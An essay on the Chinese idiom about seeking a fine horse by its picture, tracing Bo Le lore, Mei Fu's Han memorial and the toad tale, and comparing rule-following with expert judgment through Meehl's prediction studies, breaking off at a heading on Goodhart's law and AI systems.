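# "Looking for a steed by its picture": the Chinese idiom about following a description without judgment

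## How fine horses were judged in early China

Àn tú suǒ jì (按图索骥) is a Chinese idiom that means "following a picture to seek a fine horse". People mostly use it to criticise someone who follows a picture, a list of features or any written specification without judgment. The wording goes back to a memorial by the Han dynasty official Mei Fu, but people usually explain it with a joke in which the son of Bo Le, the most famous horse judge of early China, uses his father's manual to look for a fine horse and comes back with a toad. Transparent Language's *Chinese Idioms (Vol. 5)* (2012) gives the looser English version "judge a horse by the book".

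Early China had books on how to pick a horse, and rulers took them seriously. The father in the story was said to be the best judge of horses who ever lived.

### Bo Le and the need for good horses

Chinese states needed horses for war. Archaeologists date the earliest chariot found in China to about 1200 BCE, and under the Zhou dynasty (1046–256 BCE) armies fought with chariots and aristocrats travelled in them. Riding came much later, and the first clear evidence of it dates from the late fourth century BCE. At about that time, King Wuling of Zhao (reigned 325–298 BCE) dressed his soldiers in trousers like those of the neighbouring nomads and had them shoot from horseback. Herrlee Creel, in *The Role of the Horse in Chinese History* (1965), argued that the Chinese adopted the riding horse because their nomadic enemies used it as a weapon, and that it always remained somewhat foreign. By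 tradition, the best horses and handlers came from abroad. Someone who buys a horse from far away often knows little about its breeding and must judge it mainly by its body.

Bo Le's name was Sun Yang. According to tradition, he was at the court of Duke Mu of Qin (reigned 659–621 BCE), and "Bo Le" was a title taken from the celestial being in charge of the heavenly horses. It is hard to tell how much of him is historical. The *Han Feizi*, the collected writings of the third-century BCE philosopher Han Fei, connects him with the stable of Zhao Jianzi, a minister of the state of Jin who lived more than a century after Duke Mu. Some sources treat him and the charioteer Wang Liang as the same person. Robert Harrist, in *The Legacy of Bole* (1997), treats him as the most famous of many horse experts active in the late Bronze Age.

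His name soon came to stand for recognising talent in people as well as horses. The *Shuowen Jiezi*, a dictionary of about 121 CE, defines *ji*, the last character of the idiom, as a thousand-li horse that needs a Sun Yang to recognise it. (A thousand li, about 400 kilometres, was supposedly a day's gallop.) Writers used such horses as figures for able men whom no ruler had noticed. In the *Zhanguo ce*, a collection of political anecdotes, a man called Han Ming waits three months for an interview with the chief minister of Chu, then tells him about an old *ji* hauling a salt cart up Mount Taihang. Bo Le meets it on the slope, weeps and covers it with his cape, and the horse neighs because somebody at last knows what it is. The Tang dynasty writer Han Yu (768–824) complained more harshly that thousand-li horses are common but Bo Les are rare, so the horses die in their stables under men who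 underfeed them and then announce that the empire has no good horses. Zhang (2021), in *Chinese Idioms and Their Stories*, notes that Chinese speakers still use Bo Le's name to praise people who spot young talent.

### Marks, manuals and bronze models

Horse judging (*xiangma*) was the craft of inferring a horse's ability from its appearance, using methods borrowed from the reading of human faces. Yu (2016), in *Étude sur la physiognomonie du cheval*, classes it under *xingfa*, a form of divination that used a thing's dimensions to judge whether it was lucky. According to The Public Domain Review's *Unbridled Passions*, Bo Le believed that close study of an animal's features could reveal its fundamental nature as well as its health. The craft therefore mixed stockmanship with fortune-telling, and a modern reader cannot always separate the two. Long legs and a strong back plausibly help a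 horse run, but the connection with speed is much less obvious for other features that judges looked for.

Judges worked from marks, the visible features that signal a fine horse. The *Lüshi Chunqiu*, an encyclopedic work compiled around 239 BCE, names ten masters who each examined a different part of the animal. In John Knoblock and Jeffrey Riegel's translation (2000), Hanfeng Shi examined the teeth, Ma Chao the forehead, Zinu Li the eyes, Wey Ji the whiskers, Xu Bi the rump, Toufa He the chest, Guan Qing the lips and throat, and Chen Pei the legs and hooves. Qin Ya examined the front of the horse and Zan Jun the rear. Each could tell from the part he examined whether the joints were sound, whether the horse would be clumsy or fast, and how sturdy it was.

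A century later the *Huainanzi*, a philosophical collection made for Liu An, the king of Huainan, mentioned Bo Le together with three of these ten and remarked that their methods all differed but their understanding of horses was the same. If that is right, no single mark makes a horse fine. A good forehead is evidence of something the judge cannot see directly, and someone who knows horses well enough can reach the same judgment from the teeth.

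In 1973 archaeologists excavating at Mawangdui, in Changsha, found part of a manual on judging horses in a tomb that BabelStone dates to 168 BCE. Scholars call the damaged text the *Classic of Horse Physiognomy*. Its writer already treats Bo Le as the standard and uses the language of a builder's tools to praise the horses he chose, with the curved and the straight "exactly even". Archaeologists have also found manuscripts on judging dogs at two other sites, Yinqueshan and Shuanggudui.

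The book in the joke also had a real counterpart, now lost. The bibliography in the *Book of Sui* (636 CE) includes *Bo Le's Classic of Horse Physiognomy*, which had disappeared after the Liang dynasty (502–557). Bo Le almost certainly did not write it. In a study of early veterinary texts, Robert Imrie and colleagues (2001) point out that Chinese writers often published under the name of a hero who had died centuries earlier. In *按图索骥 (Looking for a Steed by Its Picture)*, a modern retelling, the father's manual has illustrations as well as a list of traits, which would explain the picture in the idiom.

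The fullest early source on the marks of a good horse is the *Qimin yaoshu*, a farming handbook from about 544 CE. It compares the parts of a horse to those of a state. The head is the king and should be square, the eyes are the prime ministers and should be radiant, the spine is the general and should be strong, the belly and chest are the city walls and should be extended, and the legs are the local officials and should be long. The comparison would have made the list easy to remember. The handbook then gives more practical advice, telling the judge to begin with the head, which should be high, erect and heavy, with so little flesh that it resembles the skinned head of a rabbit.

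"High", "heavy" and "long" mean high, heavy and long for a horse. A reader who has handled hundreds of horses makes that comparison without noticing. It is an unstated condition, which the writer takes for granted. The most basic one in a horse manual is that the animal is a horse.

Some experts tried to improve on written descriptions with bronze models. The horse expert Dongmen Jing presented Emperor Wu of Han (reigned 141–87 BCE) with a cast-bronze horse and written instructions for using it to judge live ones. Under Emperor Guangwu (reigned 25–57 CE), the general Ma Yuan did much the same. In his inscription, he listed four generations of his teachers and called horses "the foundation of military might". A bronze horse can show details that a written description leaves vague, such as how high a "high head" should be. It can also combine the best form of every feature, which few living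 horses do. Some Chinese scholars have suggested that the famous "Flying Horse" from a Han tomb in Gansu was a model of this kind, showing a superior horse in motion.

### The horse that did not kick

The people who handed down this craft also told stories in which its rules fail. One, in the *Han Feizi*, is about the humble skill of spotting a horse that kicks. Bo Le taught it to two men, who went to Zhao Jianzi's stable to practise. One picked out a kicker. The other walked up behind the horse and patted its rump three times, but it did nothing. The first man assumed he had misjudged.

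His companion told him he had not. The horse had a bad shoulder and swollen knees. To kick, a horse has to lift its hind legs and throw its weight onto its forelegs, and swollen knees will not take the weight, so this horse could not lift its hind legs at all. "You were skillful in selecting kicking horses," he says in W. K. Liao's translation (1939), but not in noticing the knees. (Liao has short shoulders where a more recent translation has a sprained one. The explanation turns on the knees either way.)

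The pupil had applied the rule correctly, using the marks he had learned to pick a horse that was inclined to kick. To kick, though, the horse also needed sound forelegs, an unstated condition of the rule. He nearly made a worse mistake when, after one failed test, he was ready to conclude that he had misjudged the horse. If he had given up his marks on that evidence, he would not have recognized the next horse inclined to kick, whose knees might be fine.

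A modern note to the story draws the lesson that one should never judge rigidly by past experience. That is partly right, though the companion kept the rule and added an account of how a kick works. Bo Le could have added a line to his teaching about checking the knees, but a horse can fail to kick for many other reasons, such as a short tether or exhaustion, and he could never have listed them all. Someone who understands the mechanics can recognise an exception that nobody has written down. Han Fei himself draws a different moral. He quotes the philosopher Hui Shi, who said that an ape shut in a cage is no different from a pig, and concludes that people cannot show their ability when circumstances prevent it.

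In another, more cynical story from Han Fei, Bo Le taught the men he disliked to recognise thousand-li horses and the men he liked to recognise ordinary ones. Such superb horses seldom come up for sale, so even an accurate knowledge of their marks earns a man little, while ordinary horses are sold every day.

### The yellow mare

The most radical doubt about marks comes in a story from the *Huainanzi*. Duke Mu remarks that Bo Le is getting old and asks whether anyone in his family could take over the search for horses. Bo Le replies that one can judge a good horse by its build, looks, sinews and bones, but the best horse in the world seems hardly to be there and "raises no dust and leaves no tracks". He says his sons can judge a good horse but not the best one. (The sons are competent here, so the son with the toad looks like a later invention to mock the family.) He instead recommends Jiufang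 Gao, a man who carries his loads and gathers his firewood.

The duke sends Jiufang Gao out to find a horse. After three months he returns and reports a yellow mare at Shaqiu, but the duke's men go to fetch it and find a black stallion. The duke complains to Bo Le that a man who cannot tell a horse's colour or sex can't know anything about horses. Bo Le sighs and says this is why Jiufang Gao is a thousand or ten thousand times the better judge. He explains that Jiufang Gao attends to what is inside the horse and ignores the outside, looking only at what he needs to see. When the horse arrives, it turns out to be superb.

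Bo Le's defence of the report is partly right. A horse's coat does not make it fast, and a judge who gives his whole attention to how an animal moves may well forget its colour. The *Lüshi Chunqiu* describes Bo Le himself as so intent on horses that he saw nothing else. But Bo Le also treats the errors as proof of mastery, which they are not, because a careless man, or one who had never been to Shaqiu, could have brought back the same report. Before the horse arrived, the duke could not tell whether he had hired a master or a man like that. He could check the colour and the sex, and both were wrong, but he had only Bo Le's word for the horse's quality, which was what he cared about.

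A manual does have an advantage, because a groom can check a judge's choice against features such as a high head and bright eyes. Jiufang Gao gave the duke no such features, and his report was a bad guide to finding a particular horse. The story does not explain how the duke's men, sent for a yellow mare, knew to bring back a black stallion.

The *Huainanzi*'s compilers used the story of Jiufang Gao to illustrate a line from the *Laozi* about great skill looking clumsy, so they needed the horse he brought back to be a good one. Liu An's *The Essential Huainanzi* describes the chapter containing the story as a string of short anecdotes, of a kind found in several early anthologies, and leaves open whether the compilers copied older books or drew on a common stock. The tale also produced the idiom "mare, stallion, black, yellow", which means the superficial features of a thing and is the title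 of another modern retelling, *牝牡骊黄 (The Black and the Yellow)*.

Liu An's compilers accepted some outward signs as evidence. Elsewhere in the collection they observe that anyone who sees an elephant's tusk knows the animal was bigger than an ox, and a horse judge reasons the same way. They also mock a man who drops his sword from a moving boat and notches the side to mark the spot, planning to look for it there later. The notch correctly marks where the sword went over the side, but it would help him find the sword only if the boat stayed still.

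The Daoists made a more sweeping objection, to judging and training horses at all. The *Zhuangzi* chapter that the Chinese Text Project titles *Horses's Hoofs* treats Bo Le as a criminal. In it, horses are content to eat grass, drink water and rub necks until he brands, bridles and stables them, and more than half are dead by the end of his training. For this writer, a "fine horse" is only one that suits people's purposes, and a better judge would do more harm than a poor one.

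Rulers mostly took the opposite view and wanted a Bo Le of their own. The *Lüshi Chunqiu* says that one excellent judge is worth more than ten good horses, and that a wise ruler rides as a passenger, leaving the choice of horse to Bo Le and the reins to a master charioteer. This works as long as the judge is skilled and honest. Another tale in the *Zhanguo ce* shows how readily people trusted such a judge. A merchant stood in the market with a fine horse for three days, and nobody looked at it. He paid Bo Le to walk round the horse, leave, and glance back at it on his way out. Within a morning the offers had risen tenfold. The horse was a good one, but the bidders had no new evidence of that, since a merchant with a bad horse could have offered Bo Le the same fee.

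## From a Han memorial to the tale of the toad

The idiom àn tú suǒ jì comes from a sentence about choosing officials. 漢典's *按圖索驥*, the idiom's entry in a large online Chinese dictionary, traces the wording to a memorial that Mei Fu sent to Emperor Cheng of Han (reigned 33–7 BCE) and does not mention a toad. The joke about the toad is probably much younger, and the son in it makes a different mistake from the one Mei Fu saw at court.

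### Mei Fu's complaint

Mei Fu was a minor official from Shouchun, in what is now Anhui. He studied the classics in the capital, Chang'an, and rose no higher than commandant of Nanchang before he resigned and went home. From there he kept sending the emperor advice through the local authorities, and asked to borrow a light carriage so that he could come and answer questions in person. The court turned him down each time. His biography, which includes the memorial, is in chapter 67 of the *Book of Han*, the first-century history of the dynasty. The chapter is online at the Chinese Text Project under the title *楊胡朱梅云傳*.

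The emperor had left the government largely to his mother's brother, the general Wang Feng. Wang Zhang, the governor of the capital district, criticised Wang Feng, who brought about his death in 24 BCE. Mei Fu wrote that the punishment had reached Wang Zhang's wife and children, and that every minister knew it was wrong but none dared to argue. He suggested that the emperor check how bad things were by passing petitions he himself approved of to the commandant of justice, the chief legal officer, who, he said, would be certain to call them improper and gravely disrespectful.

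The biography introduces the memorial as if Wang Feng were still in charge, but Mei Fu probably wrote it later. In it he mentions a band of escaped convicts led by Su Ling, whose revolt historians usually date to 14 BCE. By then Wang Feng had been dead for about eight years, though his family was still powerful.

Mei Fu's main charge was that the court no longer attracted able men. The emperor had abandoned the way of the hegemons, the strong lords who dominated China as the power of the Zhou kings declined. He wanted to choose the men of the present by the methods of the Three Dynasties (Xia, Shang and Zhou), which Han scholars regarded as a golden age. Mei Fu compared this to looking for a fine horse in the market after studying Bo Le's picture, and said it was already clear that the emperor would not find one. The picture shows a horse, but the partly machine-made English version on the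 Chinese Text Project has "a picture of Bo Le", which makes it a portrait of the man.

Mei Fu does not describe the ancient methods, but his counterexamples suggest why he objected to them. According to Mei Fu, Gaozu, the founder of the Han (reigned 202–195 BCE), rewarded achievement without looking into a man's past. He overlooked the faults of Chen Ping, a former fugitive, and gained a chief strategist whom a court that insisted on a clean record would have missed. Duke Huan of Qi employed a former enemy. Duke Wen of Jin even summoned the Zhou king, which no vassal had a right to do.

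The same chapter of the *Book of Han* contains such a case. Under Emperor Cheng's father, a county official named Jia proposed giving Zhu Yun, a former brawler who had turned to scholarship at forty, a trial as imperial counsellor, one of the highest posts. The minister Kuang Heng objected that even the sage king Yao had tested his successor Shun before giving him rank, and that Zhu Yun had repeatedly broken the law and gone on the run. Jia had asked only for a trial, but the court punished him for the recommendation. Kuang Heng's caution was still reasonable. Zhu Yun later became a magistrate, and investigators found him guilty of murder, although they worked for a chancellor he had attacked in his memorials. A ruler who ignores men's records may gain someone like Chen Ping, but he will also appoint some men who offend again.

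In a second comparison, Mei Fu wrote that using the methods of settled peace to govern what the violent Qin dynasty had left behind was like running an army market by the rites of a village banquet. At these banquets, neighbours drank together in a fixed order that honoured the old, while soldiers trading in a camp needed other rules. Elsewhere in the chapter, an army inspector cuts through a camp wall to make room for a trading area, and an officer named Hu Jian has him dragged from his seat and beheaded. Emperor Wu's decree approving the execution quoted a military treatise, which said that the manners of the state should not enter the army, nor those of the army the state.

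The banquet illustrates Mei Fu's point more clearly than the horse does. He argues that the old methods had outlived the conditions they needed. The Qin had broken up the old land system and the ranks of nobility, he says, and after that anyone who tried to rule in the ancient way failed. The banquet's rites work well in a village, and he likewise never suggests that Bo Le's picture was a bad one. The picture fits his argument only loosely, because the marks of a good horse do not go out of date as institutions do.

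Mei Fu instead wanted any commoner who asked for an audience to go to the imperial secretariat and explain his proposal. If it was usable, he would receive a small salary and a bundle of silk. Duke Huan had once received a man who had only the multiplication table to offer, in the hope of attracting greater things. Mei Fu called such rewards the whetstone on which Gaozu had sharpened his age. A picture can at best help a buyer recognise a horse already in the market, whereas Mei Fu expected rewards to bring able men forward.

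Mei Fu had an obvious interest in the proposal, since by his own count the emperor had refused him three times. He was also recommending an old model himself, writing that those who followed Gaozu's methods had order and those who did not had chaos. But Gaozu had won his throne in a civil war and had been dead for some 180 years, so the emperor could fairly have asked whether the conditions for Gaozu's methods still held. Mei Fu's best answer was Emperor Wen (reigned 180–157 BCE), who kept to those methods in quieter times and, Mei Fu says, nearly brought the world to peace.

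Emperor Cheng did not accept the advice. According to the biography, this was because Mei Fu was an isolated man far from court and had attacked the Wang family. When Wang Mang, another member of that family, took control of the government, Mei Fu left his wife and children and disappeared. Someone later reported seeing him working under a false name as a gatekeeper at the market in Wu.

### The four characters

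Mei Fu's sentence has the picture, the horse and the search, but its wording differs from the idiom's. He wrote "examine" (察) and "seek" (求) where the idiom has "follow" (按) and "search for" (索), and he called the horse a *qiji* (騏驥) instead of a *ji*.

The four characters appear together in a poem that Yuan Jue (1266–1327) addressed to his nephew, which the dictionary 漢典 quotes. The poem says that following a picture to seek a fine horse is an art that hardly works. The dictionary's other example is from Zhao Fang (1319–1369), whom it labels a Ming writer although he lived nearly all his life under the Yuan. Zhao was discussing the *Book of Burial*, a classic on choosing lucky sites for graves. He complained that people who go by the picture mostly go wrong over black and yellow, mare and stallion. He was alluding to Jiufang Gao, who ignored a horse's colour and sex, while the people Zhao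 criticised apparently paid attention to little else.

Both men already used the phrase as a criticism, and neither explained it in the lines quoted, so they probably expected readers to recognise it. It was in use by 1327 at the latest. Yuan Jue may not have coined it, since dictionary examples illustrate a meaning and are not always the earliest uses.

### The son's report

People usually credit the toad tale to *Yilin fashan* (藝林伐山), a miscellany by the Ming scholar Yang Shen (1488–1559). In the version that circulates under his name, Bo Le's manual says that a fine horse has a high forehead, prominent eyes and hooves like stacked cakes of brewing yeast. His son takes the book out to look for such a horse and finds a large toad. He tells his father he has found a horse much like the one in the book, except for its hooves. Bo Le knows his son is a fool, and his anger turns to laughter.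 He replies that this horse is too fond of jumping for anyone to drive.

The son is more careful than people give him credit for. He checks three marks, finds two and admits that the third is missing. With real horses, accepting a partial match would be sensible, because few match a manual at every point. But the toad has no hooves at all, and the son treats this as a small fault in their shape. Bo Le could not have prevented the mistake by describing hooves better, because he wrote the list to help readers choose between horses, and his son used it to decide whether an animal was a horse.

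Bo Le never tells his son that the animal is a toad. He pretends it is a horse and complains about how it would perform, which is what a horse buyer should care about. The retelling *按图索骥 (Looking for a Steed by Its Picture)* gives Bo Le two replies. In one the "horse" loves to jump but cannot run, and in the other it looks a bit like a horse but cannot be ridden. The mention of riding suits Bo Le's age of chariots less well than driving would.

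### How old the joke is

The same retelling gives its source as "Chaoye Hezai", which must be a slip for *Chaoye qianzai* (朝野僉載), a collection of anecdotes by the Tang official Zhang Zhuo, who died in the Kaiyuan era (713–741). A Tang version would be about eight centuries older than Yang Shen's book. It would also predate the known uses of the four-character phrase, so the phrase might have come from the tale.

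No Tang version of the toad tale is confirmed. Even if the tale turned up in a modern edition of Zhang Zhuo's *朝野佥载*, the entry might not be his. According to the catalogue note to the work, it originally had twenty chapters and now has six. Some entries describe events after the Kaiyuan era, so later writers must have added them. The 1979 edition draws on later compilations and includes a supplement.

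Yang Shen can't be relied on to quote older texts accurately either. The Japanese scholar 材木谷, in *謝肇淛『文海披沙』の一条について*, discusses a remark about him by the critic Xie Zhaozhe (1567–1624). Yang had quoted the Tang poet Bai Juyi as comparing the stone of a lychee to the tuning peg of a zither. Xie checked Bai's collected works and found that the comparison was to a loquat. He concluded that Yang must have changed the text on purpose, but added that the tuning peg was better.

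Yang Shen is unlikely to have copied the three marks in the tale from Bo Le's manual, which had been lost for about a thousand years when he was writing. He could have found them quoted in another book, improved them as he did the lychee, or made them up. A high forehead and prominent eyes fit a toad so well that he may have invented or altered these marks to suit the story.

Unless an earlier version of the joke turns up, the phrase is older, since Yuan Jue died more than 150 years before Yang Shen was born. The dates would fit a storyteller inventing a foolish character to go with a familiar phrase about pictures and horses.

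### Coming back with nothing

In Mei Fu's comparison, the buyer comes home without a horse, just as the emperor turns away good men because they do not fit the description. Bo Le's son makes the opposite mistake and brings home a toad because it nearly fits. The two mistakes need different remedies. Kuang Heng already knew the ancient precedents well enough to cite them, and if Mei Fu was right, the court needed a different method, not better knowledge of them. The son could have kept his father's list unchanged and only needed to know that it was for comparing horses.

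The emperor's mistake is also harder to notice than the son's. Everyone except the son can see that he has brought back a toad, but a court that rejects men like Chen Ping never finds out what they would have done. It can easily decide, like the horse owners Han Yu complained of, that the country has no talent.

Some modern retellings blur this difference. In Zhang's version, the son copies the picture from the book and searches all day without finding a horse that fits, which is the mistake Mei Fu described. He then sees the toad on his way home and takes it for a horse. Zhang also changes the marks to a strong brow and deep-set eyes, which weakens the joke because a toad's eyes bulge.

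Zhang's retelling opens with the duke of Qin asking the ageing Bo Le whether he has passed on his skill. The scene closely resembles the start of the Jiufang Gao story, but here Bo Le has nobody to recommend. He says his only son is stupid and that he will have to write a book.

Other retellings borrow from other parts of the Bo Le legend. A post on a language-learning forum by vann0000 (2009), in *Chinese Idioms*, includes the old horse hauling salt, which originally had nothing to do with the son. Both that post and Transparent Language set the story in the Spring and Autumn period (770–476 BCE), when Bo Le is supposed to have lived, but the earliest evidence for the toad dates from some two thousand years later.

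## What the idiom means now, and when fixed rules do better than judgment

Modern dictionaries give àn tú suǒ jì two meanings, one of them close to praise. An entry in 漢典, taken from a Taiwanese dictionary of standard Mandarin, first defines it as clinging to set methods without adapting. The second definition is to search by following a lead, with a note that a lead makes the job easy. On the same page, the German gloss gives only the first sense, "proceed strictly by the scheme", and the French gloss gives only the second, "follow a trail to find something".

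The critical sense seems to be the older one. The page's two old quotations, from Yuan Jue and Zhao Fang, are both critical, and it has none for the neutral sense. The synonyms it lists mean reading aloud from the book and copying mechanically. A worksheet for Hong Kong schools also teaches the critical sense. It presents the toad tale under the theme of adapting to circumstances, and pupils are meant to conclude that one must not cling to established rules. The tale suits that lesson badly, because the son did adapt when he ignored the requirement about hooves. If he had followed the description strictly, he would have rejected the toad.

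The online dictionary Hanbook lists the neutral sense first. Its example is the Michelin Guide, which lets tourists "follow the picture" and easily find the best restaurants. The idiom isn't meant to mock the tourists, who have a few evenings in the city and cannot try every restaurant, while the guide's inspectors have tried many. The address in the guide only has to get them to the restaurant, and they will notice if it has closed. The stars are harder to get right, because they predict how a meal will taste, much as Bo Le's marks predict how a horse will run.

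### The boat and the shoes

Chinese has other idioms about people who trust a sign too much. Speakers use some of them for much the same purpose, though the stories describe different mistakes.

The idiom *kè zhōu qiú jiàn* (刻舟求剑) comes from the story of a man who notches his boat to find a dropped sword. In the *Lüshi Chunqiu*, he stands for rulers who govern by old laws after the times have changed. This is really Mei Fu's complaint about the emperor, and the boat story would have illustrated it better than the horse story.

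In *Zhèng rén mǎi lǚ* (郑人买履), a story from the *Han Feizi*, a man of Zheng wants new shoes. He measures his feet but leaves the measurement at home. At the market he finds the shoes, realises what he has forgotten and goes back for it. By the time he returns, the market has closed. Asked why he did not try the shoes on, he answers that he would rather trust the measurement than himself. The measurement may be accurate and up to date, but he is wrong to prefer it to his own feet, which he had with him all along. Han Fei aimed the story at people who consult the ancient kings instead of attending to the business of the state. It has something in common with Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it, although the man's measurement has not been distorted in this way.

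Bo Le's son makes a different mistake by using his father's list on an animal it was never meant for. The list has not gone out of date, and he cannot directly see the speed he is looking for when a horse is standing in a market.

The man of Zheng could have tried the shoes on, but a horse buyer has no test that easy. He must go by outward signs, and he can either add them up by a fixed rule or let an experienced judge weigh them. Psychologists have compared the two methods many times, and the judge usually does no better than the rule and often does worse. People who use the idiom as a reproach assume that the judge does better.

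### Clerks and counsellors

The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl define the two methods by how they combine information already gathered. In the clinical method, a person thinks the case over, perhaps with colleagues, while the mechanical method uses a formal procedure such as an equation. Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly relevance was judged. In all but one, the mechanical predictions were about as good as the clinician's or better, a result Meehl called the "brute fact", as quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

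One of the studies, by Theodore Sarbin, followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put two numbers for each student, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation based on an earlier group. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, predicted the same students' grades using both numbers, further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. The clerk's predictions correlated .45 with the men's actual grades and .70 with the women's. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 would be useless.) The counsellors' predictions correlated .35 and .69. The difference was not statistically significant, so the counsellors' extra information and training did not measurably improve their predictions.

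Ernest Burgess used an even simpler rule on 1,000 paroles from three Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the crime, the sentence and the prisoner's age, and counted how many favoured success and how many did not, without weighting them. Predictions of success from this count were right 76 per cent of the time, and two prison psychiatrists did slightly better, at 85 and 80 per cent. Its predictions of failure were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with only 30 and 51 per cent for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also set cases aside as doubtful, while the count produced a prediction for every prisoner. But Burgess was using paroles whose outcomes were already on record, which is easier than forecasting.

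Another comparison suggests that experts can see the relevant features well enough but go wrong when they combine them. Experienced readers of social work files rated specific features of clients' first interviews, and a crude formula combined the ratings. In a fresh sample of 47 cases, the formula's results correlated .52 with a rating of the clients' later progress. Three of the same readers then predicted progress directly from the interviews. Their predictions had no validity and did not agree with one another. By analogy, the best way to judge a horse might be to have Bo Le rate its forehead and eyes, then combine his ratings with a fixed formula.

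Meehl was cautious about generalizing from these results. Nearly all the studies predicted one of three outcomes: success in training, return to crime, or recovery from serious mental illness. He thought Sarbin's sweeping conclusion in favour of statistics was premature. Readers often knew little about the clinicians' skill, and one clinician was described only as a Bavarian physician. Some equations had an unfair advantage because researchers had fitted them to the same people whose outcomes they then "predicted". On the other hand, eight of the fifteen studies that combined several variables did not use the best formula available, because the weights were set by judgment or some other crude method.

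He also considered the argument that the formula should be compared with the best clinician, not the average one. A 1936 comparison at Harvard gives this argument some support. Three members of the freshman dean's office and an equation each predicted the grades of 100 students, and one of the three beat the equation, which came second. But the difference was too small to be significant in a sample of that size. When several predictors are nearly equal, the one who comes first may have been lucky, and only a longer study could show whether the same person stays ahead.

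### What later studies added

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined the results of 136 studies on human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was on average about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians' predictions. Depending on the analysis, it did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and clinicians did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, perhaps half, the two did about equally well. In a later preface to his book, Meehl put the clinicians' share at no more than 5 per cent, slightly below the published range.

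The advantage held across different tasks, kinds of judge and levels of experience. It was larger when the clinicians had interviewed the person, so the interview, which one would expect to help them, apparently did not. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered only mental health practitioners in 67 studies from 56 years, also favoured statistical methods, though it found their accuracy only "somewhat greater".

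That is a modest advantage. With so many ties, the strongest argument for a formula is often that it rarely does much worse than judgment and costs almost nothing to run. Meehl thought the cost was an ethical matter. In a 1986 follow-up paper, he wrote that charging a patient or the taxpayer ten times as much for a less accurate forecast was not sound practice, even if it felt much warmer.

Figures about groups are useful in deciding about a particular patient or horse, despite the common objection that they reveal nothing about an individual case. A man who will buy only one horse in his life still does better to choose it from a type that turns out well nine times in ten. He may be unlucky, but he would be foolish to ignore the odds just because he is buying only once.

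The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further, arguing that experts making important decisions would often do better to ignore most of the evidence, and sometimes to use "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve" and accept the child's answer. They add that finding the formula takes expertise. In theory, this is quite close to the arrangement in Bo Le's family, where the father supplied the knowledge and the son only had to apply it.

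This research gives only limited support to horse manuals. Burgess's 21 facts came with a record of who had succeeded on parole, but no surviving record shows that anyone tested whether horses with high foreheads run faster than horses with low ones. If a mark has no connection with speed, applying it consistently won't help anyone choose a faster horse. The crude weights in Meehl's studies do suggest that a manual would not need to be exact, because a simple tally can work well if most of the marks bear on the result. The son made a simple tally when he counted two marks out of three.

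### The broken leg

Meehl thought that people should sometimes overrule a formula. *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957) gives his fullest account of his best-known exception. A sociologist has an equation that uses a professor's age, academic subject and introversion to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and it gives a probability of .90. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg, and any sensible sociologist would abandon the equation's prediction.

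The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare. None of the 750 people the sociologist studied had one, so he had no data from which to give it a weight. He does not need data to judge its effect, because he knows that injuries like this keep people from moving about and that activities like going to the cinema require moving about. This general knowledge is enough even for someone who has never seen a person with a broken leg stay at home.

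The toad is a case of this kind. It has two of the three marks. The list doesn't mention species because buyers at a horse fair choose only among horses, yet the toad's species settles the matter. An animal the size of a fist cannot pull a chariot, however high its forehead. Anyone can see this without Bo Le's skill, which is why the story works as a joke.

The professor's case differs from the toad's because the equation was meant for people like him, and the sociologist could have used it for him on any other night, while the manual was never meant for toads. Han Fei's horse with the swollen knees is closer to the professor, since the rule about kickers was at least meant for horses.

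### Why people override too often

A broken leg justifies setting a formula aside, but experts who are free to do so whenever they see fit find too many similar exceptions. The professor's leg has three features that most tempting exceptions lack: the doctor can be sure of it, it almost guarantees the outcome, and the link between them does not depend on a disputed theory. An interviewer's impression that a candidate seemed unusually determined, for example, has none of these features.

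Overriding a fairly accurate rule can also make the results worse, even when the judge has some insight. Suppose a rule sorts 100 horses into fast and slow and gets 80 right, and a judge reverses its verdict on 20 of them. If he chooses no better than chance, the rule was right on 16 of those and wrong on 4, so he corrects 4 mistakes, makes 16 new ones, and lowers the total to 68. If the horses he picks are twice as likely as average to be ones the rule gets wrong, it was wrong on 8 of the 20, and he still loses 4 overall. He improves the total only if the rule is wrong on more than half of the horses he picks. An ordinary doubt, even a well-informed one, usually doesn't meet that standard, though a broken leg easily does.

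One of Meehl's studies comes close to testing this. Fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 students, and eleven of them were less accurate than an equation with two variables. The other three were more accurate, but not significantly. Counsellors who already knew the equation's prediction still tended to do worse than the equation, though that result was only borderline significant. But poor predictors did as well as good ones when they could consult its predictions.

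Hiring shows the same pattern. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers but left the hiring decision to managers. Managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires on average. Some may have known things the test missed, but not enough to make up for their mistakes.

Experience does little to correct the habit, because the evidence is one-sided. A manager who hires someone against the test's advice can see how that person does, but when he turns down someone the test recommended, he never finds out how that person would have done. Pride and income also matter. In 1986 Meehl gave several reasons for his colleagues' resistance, including fear for their jobs and a sense that using an equation on a person treats him "like a white rat". Someone who has spent thirty years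 learning to judge horses will dislike a rule that only requires counting to three, and will probably find reasons to make exceptions to it.

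## How the tale compares with Goodhart's law and with AI systems

The studies that compared formulas with experts used features that did not change in response to the formulas. The prisoners in Ernest Burgess's records could not change their age or their crime to do better on a count he had not yet made. But horse breeders and people who want a government post can respond to a list of marks. When they do, the list tends to become a less reliable measure, as Goodhart's law describes.

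### A remark about money

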